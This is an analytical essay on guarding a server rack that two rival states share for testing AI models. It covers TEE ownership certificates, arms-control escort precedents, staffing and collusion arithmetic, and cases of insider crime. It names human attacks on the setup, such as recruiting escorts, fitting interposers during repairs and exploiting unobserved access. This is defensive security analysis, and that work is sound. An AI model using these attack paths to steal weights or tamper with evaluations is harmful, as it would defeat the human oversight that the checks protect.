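Locks and seals reassure people in the building, but each state also has to be sure it is sending its secrets to the right machine. A record of the rack's processor identities protects against the use of a key stolen from another machine. Two recent schemes turn such a record into signed ownership certificates.

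*Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, a company that runs TEEs for cryptocurrency trading, describes Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has a permanent identity number, and the whole machine generates a second number when it first starts. The owner keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a certificate naming itself as the owner of the machine with that second number. The machine's signed statements about its software include the same number, so a remote user can check it against the certificate. If the owner sells the machine, a factory reset generates a new number, and the old certificate no longer matches.

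TEE Anchor, Sakurai's 2026 scheme, works similarly but uses an identity number from the processor itself. The organisation confirms the number from data the manufacturer has signed, then issues a certificate for it. After the normal attestation check, a user compares the processor's number with the certified one. This exposes a stolen key because the manufacturer's own certificate ties each key to the processor it came from.

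The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors. Sakurai's software also supports AMD processors and a design from Arm, though support for Arm was tested only in simulation because no hardware was available. The software does not cover the AI chips in the rack, so the states would have to record those chips' identities separately.

A joint body could adapt either scheme, though neither was designed for two rival governments. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), the draft standard for Intel's certificates, allows the signer to be someone other than the owner. A joint commission could therefore sign for a rack the host owns. It could protect its signing key with a 2-of-2 scheme, so that issuing a certificate would require both states to agree.

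Alternatively, each state could sign its own certificate for the same machine, and the two states could agree to release their secrets only when both certificates were valid. This is simpler and needs no new institution. Either state could also withdraw its approval alone, which matters because Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke a single certificate. Intel's software makes certificates valid for five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise. For a shared rack, a few days would be more sensible, and certificates would be renewed only after escorts from both states had inspected the locks and seals.

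The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, already keeps a small shared register of which processors are in which places. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the alliance's approach as witness-based, and according to Sakurai the evidence can include a visit by members and tamper-evident radio tags. New entries need a majority vote. If two states were the only members, both would have to agree to each entry, but neutral members could help one state outvote the other.

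All these certificates depend on somebody guarding the machine properly. Bronk and colleagues write that a certificate is only as trustworthy as its signer. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe a related design that ties attestation to a security chip in the server. They treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", reasoning that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its customers. That may be true of a company with thousands of customers, but a government that hosts its rival's most advanced model has only one customer and may value the model's weights more than its reputation as a host.

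An interposer fitted during a repair changes neither the identity numbers nor the certificates. The states should therefore let the certificates lapse before every repair and issue new ones only after both escorts have inspected the open server and signed the record.

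## Pairing escorts from the two states

The escorts who inspect the seals, renew the certificates and watch the technician work would answer to rival governments. The US Air Force lets some allied nationals join its two-person teams, but it has no rules for pairing its people with officers from a hostile state. Arms inspectors have more relevant experience. From 1988, Soviet and American officers spent years watching each other at missile sites, under treaties that specified who could touch what and who had to be present.

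### What changes when the escorts are rivals

The owner state can assume that the testing state's escort will follow their government's orders, so it relies on its own escort, who has a strong reason to prevent theft of the weights. The testing state's escort has an equally strong reason to prevent tampering with the results. These conflicting interests partly replace the vetting that an American two-person team relies on. Each state still has to vet its own escorts, since one escort recruited by the other state may be enough to defeat the arrangement.

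Rivalry also weakens the pair in one respect. If the testing state orders its escort to help fit an interposer, only the owner state's escort has a motive to raise the alarm. The pair therefore provides two observers against an outsider but only one against either government. If that observer is tired or badly trained, nobody else will report what they miss.

Either escort may be an intelligence officer. In 1988, the American teams that received Soviet missile inspectors included counterintelligence officers as well as Russian speakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. This background doesn't have to disqualify an escort, since someone trained to notice concealment may be a good observer. But both states should assume that escorts will report home everything they see and hear, including a colleague's money troubles. The room should contain only what the work requires,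 and the escorts should know nothing about the test questions.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. It let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still produced the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where a private company had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

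Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The Americans at Votkinsk patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked what came out of the gate. They worked in pairs under American policy, and Soviet escorts and linguists attended every measurement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an opened missile canister. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation reproduces, one person from each side signed the measurements on the spot.

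At Magna the roles were reversed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials inspected the Soviet monitoring buildings when they arrived at the airport, and American escorts then installed the wiring and equipment with Soviet help. Escorts were always on site to confirm the Soviet measurements. General Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, said their task was "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as quoted by the Federation. The two team leaders met weekly and settled minor problems themselves.

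The most serious dispute concerned CargoScan, an American X-ray machine that measured a missile inside its railcar. By early 1990 the Americans considered it ready, but Soviet officials still had concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a missile left the Votkinsk plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments reviewed the problem. On 9 March the Soviet officials stopped waiting and took the missile away. The Americans could only photograph it, protest, and look inside the canister, which the Soviet side opened at their request. Two more missiles left the same day without being scanned.

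The US Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes to the procedures, and the Americans were using CargoScan by the end of March. Writing 25 years later, Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. Monitoring continued at both sites until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

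The American inspectors had the right to scan the missile but no way to hold it. The shared rack needs stronger terms, because the testing state could lose its evidence if the host removed a disputed server from the building. The two states could agree in advance to keep disputed hardware in a locked room, under both sides' seals, until both release it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds this history encouraging. He argues that because states accepted the risk of having a rival's inspectors physically close to their secrets, they might accept it for AI too once they have secure ways to inspect the chips. The precedent supports letting a rival into the building more strongly than it supports letting one stand beside an open server. An American who looked into a canister at Votkinsk could not carry off the missile, but someone beside an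 open server could steal a key short enough to write on a scrap of paper.

### Escorted visits under New START

New START, a later treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). It relied on short visits instead of resident inspectors. The host's escorts decided where inspectors could go, and the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, which the non-profit NTI has published, covered nearly everything they might handle. Inspectors brought their own measuring tapes, seals and torches. The host supplied the camera, and an escort took each picture after both sides had agreed on the angle. Inspectors could not use personal electronics at the site.

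The satellite receivers used to confirm a missile silo's location are a good example of shared custody. The host supplied the receivers, and an escort and an inspector each chose a place with known coordinates to test them. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the host's escort kept until everyone reached the silo. If the seal was broken, the inspectors recorded this and the inspection continued. The two states could use the same method for a diagnostic tool at the rack, but a broken seal would have to end the work, since the tool might have been altered to copy a key.

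Neither country could punish the other's people. An escort who saw an inspector break a rule could tell the inspection team's leader, who had to keep it from happening again. Inspectors could complain about an escort in the same way. An unresolved complaint went into the joint report, along with the other side's reply. The host could also have an inspector recalled for breaking the rules.

This worked for small breaches, but larger disputes lasted much longer. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Both countries paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Escorts who live near the rack would be less affected by closed borders, but either government could still call its people home.

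### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed a task somewhat like work at a server rack. Inspectors had to follow the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning how it was built. The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspectors. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) reports that the host's staff took every measurement and fitted every seal while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors marked the host's seals as their own with a random pattern of glitter.

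The two countries jointly built a radiation detector to check what was inside a sealed container. It showed only a green or a red light, with green meaning that the declared material was present, and then erased its data. Because a coloured light reveals so little, neither side could trust the detector without helping to design it. Both states would have to help design a rack that releases only a few scores for the same reason.

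In December 2010 Britain played the host at one of its Atomic Weapons Establishment sites, and the planners told its team to put security first and to be reactive. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the host limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors. The host gave safety as the reason, but it also found short, small visits easier to control. The inspectors thought the time limit applied only to the room with the weapon container, while the host meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing, which took up a significant part of the visit. An agreement on the rack should define which area counts as "the room" and when the time limit starts.

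Before the visit, the inspectors chose two sets of seals at random from the host's stock. They took one set away to dismantle. The host carried the other to the container in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight the whole way. The countries were friendly and had no real secrets at stake, yet both sides lost sight of the seals at times, despite extra escorts. Carrying a spare memory module to the rack is much like this task, and the sensible rule is to discard any part that either escort loses sight of and draw another. For longer journeys, both sides can seal the crate. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* required this for monitoring equipment, and both sides examined the seals together on arrival.

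The British and Norwegian planners concluded that a helpful host makes inspection easier and increases confidence in the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a similar exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 showed that this confidence could easily be disrupted.

### National escorts or an international body

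*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes three ways of staffing inspections: the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new inspection body, or the parties delegate the job to an existing organisation. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, the institutional share was 47.4 per cent.

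Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual inspections, but large numbers of states would struggle to coordinate them. They recommend a purpose-built inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members. Their figures show how often states chose each model, but not which caught more cheating. The precedents favour national escorts for a rack shared by two states. However, they also argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which is also true when only two states are involved. If one escort accuses the other, outsiders will have little reason to believe either.

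Two proposals from 2026 would use mixed teams of guards. MIRI suggests multinational guards, and unannounced inspections by people from several organisations who watch one another. Cankaya would choose both guards and inspectors from diverse backgrounds. Neither proposal specifies how many people should be in the room, who would employ them or who could overrule whom. Guards from "diverse backgrounds" also might not answer to different governments, since a team drawn from three agencies of the same state would be diverse, but one government could still give orders to all of it.

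### Choosing the team

The smallest possible team is one escort from each state. This keeps the number of people near the hardware low, but if either escort needs the toilet, everyone has to leave. With two from each state, one can watch the technician's hands while the other watches the rival escorts. Each government also faces two motivated observers instead of one. However, the room is more crowded, and a rival has more people it could try to recruit. Two from each state seems the better choice whenever a server is open.

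A third-country member could provide an independent account of a dispute. The INF Treaty required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country, but *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, let a team include inspectors from other member states. At the rack, the third-country member should never replace a missing escort or join one state in outvoting the other. Otherwise a state could bypass its rival by pressuring a small neutral country.

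Both missile treaties required at least two inspectors on each team to speak the host's language. Every escort at the rack should be able to understand what the technician and the rival escorts say to each other. A warning relayed through an interpreter may arrive too late, and the interpreter would be one more person to watch. The escorts could also practise a few commands, such as "stop", in both languages.

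The escorts need roughly equal technical skill, because a much better engineer could do something the other escort would not recognise. Recruiting them may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The gap is probably smaller for escorts, who need to understand circuit boards rather than train models.

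People who share a small room for months tend to become friends. At least half a dozen marriages came out of relationships formed at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Friendship helps to settle small problems, but it may also make an escort reluctant to report a colleague. At first, two American team leaders alternated at Votkinsk every three or four weeks, while Soviet leaders at Magna usually stayed for about two months and several returned for further tours. Repeated short tours keep experienced people available, whereas a fixed limit on service forces them out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the seven-year cap at the international chemical weapons inspectorate for a loss of talent. The two states could also draw each shift's team by lot. Six escorts on each side can form 36 opposing pairs, so any two people would seldom work together.

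Visiting escorts need immunity from arrest, or the host could jail one who raised inconvenient objections. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had diplomatic immunity, which only their own government could waive, and the host could not search their papers. A ban on searching papers would be dangerous at the rack, because an escort could write down a key and walk out with it. Escorts should enter without bags or papers and leave their notes in the room until both sides have checked them.

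Under the INF Treaty, the host could send an inspector home for breaking the rules. A state hosting shared evaluation hardware might misuse a similar power by expelling the rival's escort just before a repair. Each state should have a list of replacement escorts whom the other has already accepted, and the hardware room should stay locked until one arrives.

Living conditions matter too. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, wrote that 30 Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and could leave only under escort, after asking 24 hours ahead for permission that often did not come. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had an apartment complex with a pool and a tennis court. Because each government had people living under the other's control, each could answer bad treatment in kind, and American officials made equal treatment a guiding principle. With a single rack, the visiting state would have no such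 leverage. A neutral host would help, as would a second rack in the visiting state for testing that state's models.

Treaty inspectors have rarely had the power to stop work. If INF inspectors saw a departure from the agreed procedure for destroying a missile, they could only draw the escort's attention to it. A protest is too slow during work on a server rack, so any escort must be able to stop the work immediately, and both states must agree before it resumes. Some escorts will abuse this power to delay a test. The two states can limit such delays by requiring a written reason for every stop and sending the server to the joint workshop if the escorts cannot agree within about an hour.

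### How many people it takes

A week has 168 hours. Suppose an escort is available for 32 of them, after allowing for leave, illness and training. Keeping one seat filled day and night then takes

168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people

so one escort from each state requires six people on each side. Two from each state require 10.5, which means eleven on each side.

Votkinsk suggests that these numbers are minimums. In 1988 the Americans put four people on each shift. Shared equally among 30 residents, the work would have taken each of them about 22 hours a week. Yet Sanders, who took her turn like everyone else, later wrote of several 12-hour shifts a week. Either the shifts had grown by then or many residents were often unavailable. If the rack's escorts spend half the year at home, the pools double to 12 and 22 on each side.

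Finding 22 engineers who know the hardware, speak the other side's language and are willing to live under guard would probably be harder than paying them. Even at $500,000 a year each, two teams of eleven would cost the two states a combined $11 million a year.

The states need far fewer escorts if they keep the room locked and staff it only when it has to be open. The table compares staffing the room around the clock with staffing it 40 hours a week.

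| Team in the room | Needed day and night | Needed for 40 hours a week | If one escort steps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each state | 6 per state | 2 per state | Everyone leaves and locks the room |
| Two from each state | 11 per state | 3 per state | Work can continue, with both states still present |
| One from each state and one from a third country | 6 per state and 6 from the third country | 2 per state and 2 from the third country | Work stops if either rival state has nobody there |

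Each state would want at least one more escort in reserve, because a single illness could otherwise keep the room shut. Beyond this point, shorter opening hours do little to reduce the number of escorts needed. Even if the room opens for only eight hours a week, a team with two escorts from each state still needs all four at the same time, plus each state's reserve.

A locked room also needs operators to answer its alarms. Keeping one from each state on duty day and night takes another six people per state. These operators need to understand a sensor panel rather than a circuit board, and they never go near the hardware, so they are much easier to find. The larger drawback is that security between visits depends on the locks, seals and sensors. If an alarm sounds and nobody can explain it, the two states should treat the rack as if someone had been alone with it.

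For most of the week, locking the room is probably better than keeping escorts in it, since escorts beside a closed cabinet have little to see and are themselves a risk. During a test, when the weights and keys are in memory, the states could post one escort each outside the door. The penalties for withholding a key share should also apply to a state that fails to send its escort for an urgent repair.

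## How collusion defeats the rules

The usual case for a second guard rests on a multiplication. Let *p* be the chance that a given guard agrees to help a thief. If two guards make up their minds independently, the chance that both agree is

*p* × *p* = *p*²

If the chance *p* of winning over any one guard is 1 per cent, a thief would succeed with a lone guard once in 100 attempts and with a pair once in 10,000. The figure for the pair assumes that the thief needs both guards and that one guard's disloyalty doesn't make the other's more likely, and neither assumption is safe at a rack shared by rival states.

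### Whom an attacker has to recruit

If the testing state decides to steal the weights, its own escort is already on its side, so it needs only the owner state's escort to cooperate. That escort only has to look away while somebody fits an interposer and sign the record afterwards. The chance of success is therefore *p* rather than *p*², a hundred times higher in this example. Cankaya lists compromised inspectors and guards among the ways a hostile state could get secrets out of a monitored site.

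| Attack | Who gains | Who loses | Whose escort the attacker must recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Testing state | Owner state | The owner state's |
| Stealing the test questions | Owner state | Testing state | The testing state's |
| Turning a fail into a pass | Owner state | Testing state | The testing state's |
| Turning a pass into a fail | Testing state | Owner state | The owner state's |
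| Any of these, on behalf of an outsider | A criminal group or third country | One or both states | Both |

The multiplication therefore holds only against an outsider, and neither state gains much by demanding that its rival vet escorts more strictly. The two states also don't have to send equal numbers of escorts. The owner state has more reason to pay for a second one, because a theft of weights can't be undone.

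### The sums for a whole team

One escort per state on duty day and night requires six people on each side, and a recruiter can approach all six. The chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − *p*)^6 = 1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9 per cent

One recruit is enough, because that person will eventually be on duty when a server is open. If technicians open a server once a month and one of the six is picked at random to be on duty each time, the recruit has an 89 per cent chance of being there at least once in a year.

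With two escorts per state on duty, each side needs eleven people and the recruiter needs two of them. Subtracting the chance that nobody agrees and the chance that exactly one does leaves

1 − 0.99^11 − 11 × 0.01 × 0.99^10 = 0.5 per cent

The two recruits also have to share a shift. Eleven people can form 55 pairs, so if pairs are drawn at random, the recruits have a 1 in 55 chance of being assigned together to any given repair. Over twelve monthly repairs, the chance that they are paired at least once is about 20 per cent.

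This improvement disappears if one escort watches the technician's hands while the other watches the rival escorts. The recruiter then needs only the person watching the hands, so the relevant risk is that at least one of the eleven agrees. That risk is 10.5 per cent, higher than with six people working singly. While a server is open, both escorts from the same state should watch the technician's hands, or at least swap places without warning.

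The 1 per cent is only an illustration, as nobody has published a figure for how often a determined state manages to recruit an escort. The value of *p* also depends on the intelligence service, which chooses whom to approach, learns who has debts or a sick parent, and spends more when it has more to gain. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of a successful recruitment rises to 26.5 per cent with single escorts and 10.2 per cent with pairs, so the second escort cuts the risk by a factor of less than three instead of eleven.

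### When the escorts share a reason

The calculations so far treat each escort's decision as independent, but a single event can make several escorts easier to recruit at once. A government might cut its escorts' pay or mistreat an ethnic group, or a recruiter might learn every escort's weaknesses from a stolen personnel file. One recruit can also introduce the recruiter to others.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such an event. If it happens, each escort has a 10.5 per cent chance of agreeing to help. Otherwise the chance is 0.5 per cent. An escort picked at random is exactly as trustworthy as before, because

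0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1 per cent

The risk to a pair is nevertheless more than three times as high.

| Assumption about each escort | Six escorts, one on duty: chance of at least one recruit | Eleven escorts, two on duty: chance of at least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, independently | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 5%, independently | 26.5% | 10.2% |
| 1% on average, with a shared cause | 5.2% | 1.7% |

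A shared cause, such as a pay cut that affects both escorts, can defeat a two-person rule because the rule depends on the two not failing together. It hardly affects a system that one person can already defeat alone. Vetting escorts individually will not reveal the problem, since each may look reliable until the pay cut.

### What past insider crimes suggest

Insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). Yet people who protect such material seldom worry about conspiracies among insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders, and only a few called a group "somewhat credible".

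Bunn and Sagan contrast this with a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes. The database comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy. It contains 62 crimes, so 10 per cent is roughly six cases. Hoffman and colleagues began with 97 incidents and dropped those with too little public information or an uncooperative victim. None of the victims had security like that of a nuclear site. The figure shows that conspiracies happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would happen at a guarded rack.

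It also leaves out the crime that matters most here, which is an insider working with outsiders. Hoffman and colleagues put those cases in a separate category and considered them the closest match to a future attack on a nuclear facility. An owner state's escort who helps the testing state would belong in that category, since the escort can conspire with a foreign government without involving a colleague. Somebody who thinks conspiracies among insiders are far-fetched should still worry about the opposing pair.

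One of Bunn and Sagan's cases shows how both members of a trusted pair can fail together. In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats against the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, the authorities posted more guards at her house. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought this would damage her politically. In October two of these bodyguards killed her. One was her long-standing favourite and the other had joined recently. A check on either man years earlier could not have revealed the grievance, because it did not yet exist.

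The other case involved coercion rather than disloyalty. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by taking hostage the families of the two managers needed to open the vault. A court later acquitted one manager of taking part willingly. Holding two families is not much harder for a gang than holding one, so coercion raises the risk to a pair far above *p*².

Money is a more common motive than grievance or fear. Insiders in all three of Hoffman and colleagues' categories acted mostly for financial gain. Even those who helped terrorist groups, or stole weapons that ended up in Iran, expected payment, though they also felt some sympathy. Guards committed 41 per cent of the crimes at guarded targets, often where the written routine was adequate but nobody followed it. Few of the crimes needed elaborate planning.

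*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of workplace fraud from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $224,000 when two or more colluded. Collusion may defeat controls that would have stopped a lone thief, or larger frauds may need more people, but the data do not separate these explanations.

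Screening offers limited reassurance. Employers had run background checks on 64 per cent of the fraudsters before hiring them, and ACFE found that 88 per cent of those checks raised no concern. Most of the fraudsters who were checked therefore had nothing in their past to find. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, also had nothing in his past to find when he took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. Checks may still be useful, because the ACFE figure does not cover the applicants they kept out.

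### Whether more guards would help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire, because the extra guard might be the insider. Aircraft designers face a similar trade-off, since another engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan remarks that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact", in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

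Guards, unlike engines, know about each other, and may pay less attention because they expect a colleague to notice any problem. Four escorts around an open server might each assume that somebody else had checked the memory slot. People who feel better protected may also take more risks. Two governments reassured by the larger team might start leaving encrypted weights in the cabinet between tests.

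Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's warning that adding guards can weaken security, but not the conclusion some readers might draw, that a smaller force is safer. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. There was also no public data on how strong Sagan's effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each person's effectiveness, so a team of six is useless. Bunn showed that the team's effectiveness no longer collapses if each additional guard instead reduces each person's remaining effectiveness by 15 per cent.

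Two escorts from each state look better than one at the rack on both Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions, so their disagreement matters only for whether to add a third. If we count only the observers from the state that stands to lose something, adding a second raises the team's chance of noticing an attack from 75 per cent to 84 per cent on Sagan's assumption and 87 per cent on Bunn's. Adding a third lowers it to 83 per cent on Sagan's but raises it to 90 per cent on Bunn's. The case for a third therefore depends on a number nobody has measured.

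In a simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, adding guards first improved security and then reduced it, because infiltrators became more numerous. Shirking made the decline worse, but greater risk-taking did not cause it. The model assumes that the organisation's ability to supervise guards stays fixed as it hires, and this assumption partly produces the decline. The result is best read as a warning against hiring guards faster than supervisors can handle.

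Bunn also notes that haste can lead to weaker background checks and shorter training. This is a realistic danger when a state has to find eleven engineers who speak its rival's language. If lower standards doubled *p* to 2 per cent, the chance of two recruits among the eleven would be about 2 per cent, four times the earlier figure but still well below the 5.9 per cent for a team of six working singly.

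### The missile officers who shared exam answers

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. According to the Defense Department (2014), the investigation eventually implicated 100 officers, at a base with roughly 200 in that job. By late March, reviewers had examined 88 cases and found evidence that 79 officers had either sent, received or asked for answers, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

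Four officers at the centre of the cheating sent answers to colleagues by text message and photograph, including a photograph of a classified answer. The phones contained signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Nobody reported it during that time, although the reliability programme required officers to report concerns about colleagues. Investigators found the messages by accident while looking into suspected drug use.

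The officers wanted to score 100 per cent because commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, sometimes as the only criterion. General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that none of them needed help to reach the pass mark of 90 per cent. The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders for poor oversight, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

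The text messages and the shared pressure for perfect scores make it clear that the officers influenced one another. The number of cheaters would not prove this alone, since 79 people could in principle have cheated separately. The officers had passed one of the strictest vetting systems in the world, and their cheating still had a common cause. It is less certain that the problem was confined to Malmstrom. Investigators questioned crews at the other missile bases and found nothing, but they do not seem to have searched phones there as they did at Malmstrom.

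The officers did not conspire to steal or misuse a weapon, and we can't estimate from this case how many would have. Passing a friend an exam answer is very different from helping a foreign government. As CBS News' *Air Force fires 9 commanders in nuke missile cheating scandal* reports, crews also had to pass other tests, including a simulated launch, so the cheating probably reflected on their integrity more than their competence.

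The case is more worrying as evidence about silence, because an attacker at the rack needs only silence from the losing side's escort. Two loyal escorts might still agree not to record a gap in observation, because reporting it would mean a day of questions and a cancelled repair. Once this becomes a habit, an attacker can rely on it. The governments can make the habit less likely by not punishing escorts who honestly report small lapses, and by not ranking escorts on how clean their records are.

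The two states should also be wary of relying on written tests to qualify their escorts. After the scandal, the Air Force decided to grade its monthly tests only as pass or fail and to put more weight on watching crews at work. At the rack, an examiner from each state could hand candidates a server with a hidden device and see whether they find the device.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is probably to reduce the number of people worth recruiting. If the room stays locked except during repairs and inspections, each state needs only about four escorts, including a reserve, to have two on duty. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of two recruits among four people is 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent among eleven. But two absences would leave no margin, and a third would keep the room shut.

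Drawing each team at random prevents a recruiter from concentrating on two people who always work together. A host that can fake a fault could still wait until its recruits were on the roster and then call for a repair, so the draw needs to happen after both states have approved the repair. The host then has to fake several faults before the right pair comes up, and someone may become suspicious. However, random teams require every escort to be on call and able to work with every other, and people who rarely work together are slower to notice that a colleague is behaving oddly.

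The case for rotating staff is weaker. ACFE found a median fraud loss of $200,000 for employees with more than ten years' service and $50,000 for those with less than one. But long service often brings seniority and wider access, which could explain much of the difference. Rotation also means that more people work on the rack, and each of them could be recruited to collude. If each person has the same 1 per cent chance of being recruited, using three successive teams of six instead of one raises the chance of at least one recruit from 5.9 to 16.5 per cent. Rotation reduces the risk only if recruiting someone usually takes longer than their tour of duty.

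Higher pay addresses the most common motive, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend it to make guards more committed. Doubling the salaries assumed for two teams of eleven would cost the two states another $11 million a year, which is small compared with the value of a leading model. However, a government can outbid any salary. Escorts might be harder to tempt if their own state promised a large reward for reporting attempts to recruit them, although some would then report attempts that never happened.

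The managers of the Northern Bank were coerced, so money would not have helped them. To guard against coercion, the states can protect escorts' families and give each escort a harmless-sounding phrase that signals their own control room to stop the work. Escorts must be able to trust that nobody in the room with them will find out they used it. Such phrases will also cause some false alarms, and a rival who learned one could use it to halt a test.

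Separate reporting lines make it harder for one corrupt supervisor to bury a complaint. The owner state could take its two escorts from different agencies and have each write an account of every repair before they talk to each other. Complaints should go to an office whose files neither the escorts nor their supervisors can search. Bunn and Sagan recount that Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation.

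This arrangement adds paperwork and means more officials know about the site. It also lets a rival anonymously accuse the most vigilant escort. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple enough to start now, but think their value depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. One report could have ended the cheating at Malmstrom, where dozens of people knew about it, but if a single escort is secretly working for the other state, there may be no colleague who knows.

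Agencies also need a reason to send good people. Bunn and Sagan describe a US Army practice of giving poor performers good reviews so that another command will take them. Such people are said to be "packaged for export". Agencies would be tempted to send difficult people to a lonely posting beside a rival's engineers. The head of each state's team should therefore choose from several candidates and be free to send any of them back.

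With a third-country escort present, an attacker would have to recruit that person as well as the losing side's escort. If the losing state and the third country each supply six escorts, and *p* is 1 per cent for each escort, the chance of at least one recruit in each group is 0.3 per cent. This is slightly lower than the chance with two escorts from the losing state, and a grievance within that state's service would not affect the third-country escorts. The same six third-country escorts also protect both rivals, whereas a second national escort protects only one.

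The weakness of third-country escorts is that both rivals would try to recruit them. If each had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, the combined risk would be 2.7 per cent, which is less than half the risk with one national escort but five times the risk with two. An owner state that has enough engineers of its own should therefore add one of them first and treat the third-country escort as extra protection.

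## How distraction and short unobserved access defeat the rules

A rival doesn't need to corrupt an escort who fails to see the attack. The escort may be out of the room, be present but distracted, or watch the whole attack without recognising it. Each creates an unobserved interval, when one person could reach the hardware without a competent observer from the other side. Only the escort's absence from the room shows up in an entry log. An escort who was daydreaming, or who mistook an interposer for part of a memory module, will sign the record in good faith.

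### Watching without seeing

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the game for five seconds. Forty-six per cent of the viewers did not notice. Some versions of the film superimposed transparent images, which made the intruder harder to see, but a third of those who watched ordinary footage also missed the intruder.

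Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It gets worse as the viewer's task gets harder. Viewers who kept one count missed the intruder 36 per cent of the time, while those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes missed it 55 per cent of the time. In an older experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, only six of 28 people following one team noticed a woman with an umbrella, but people who only watched the screen always did.

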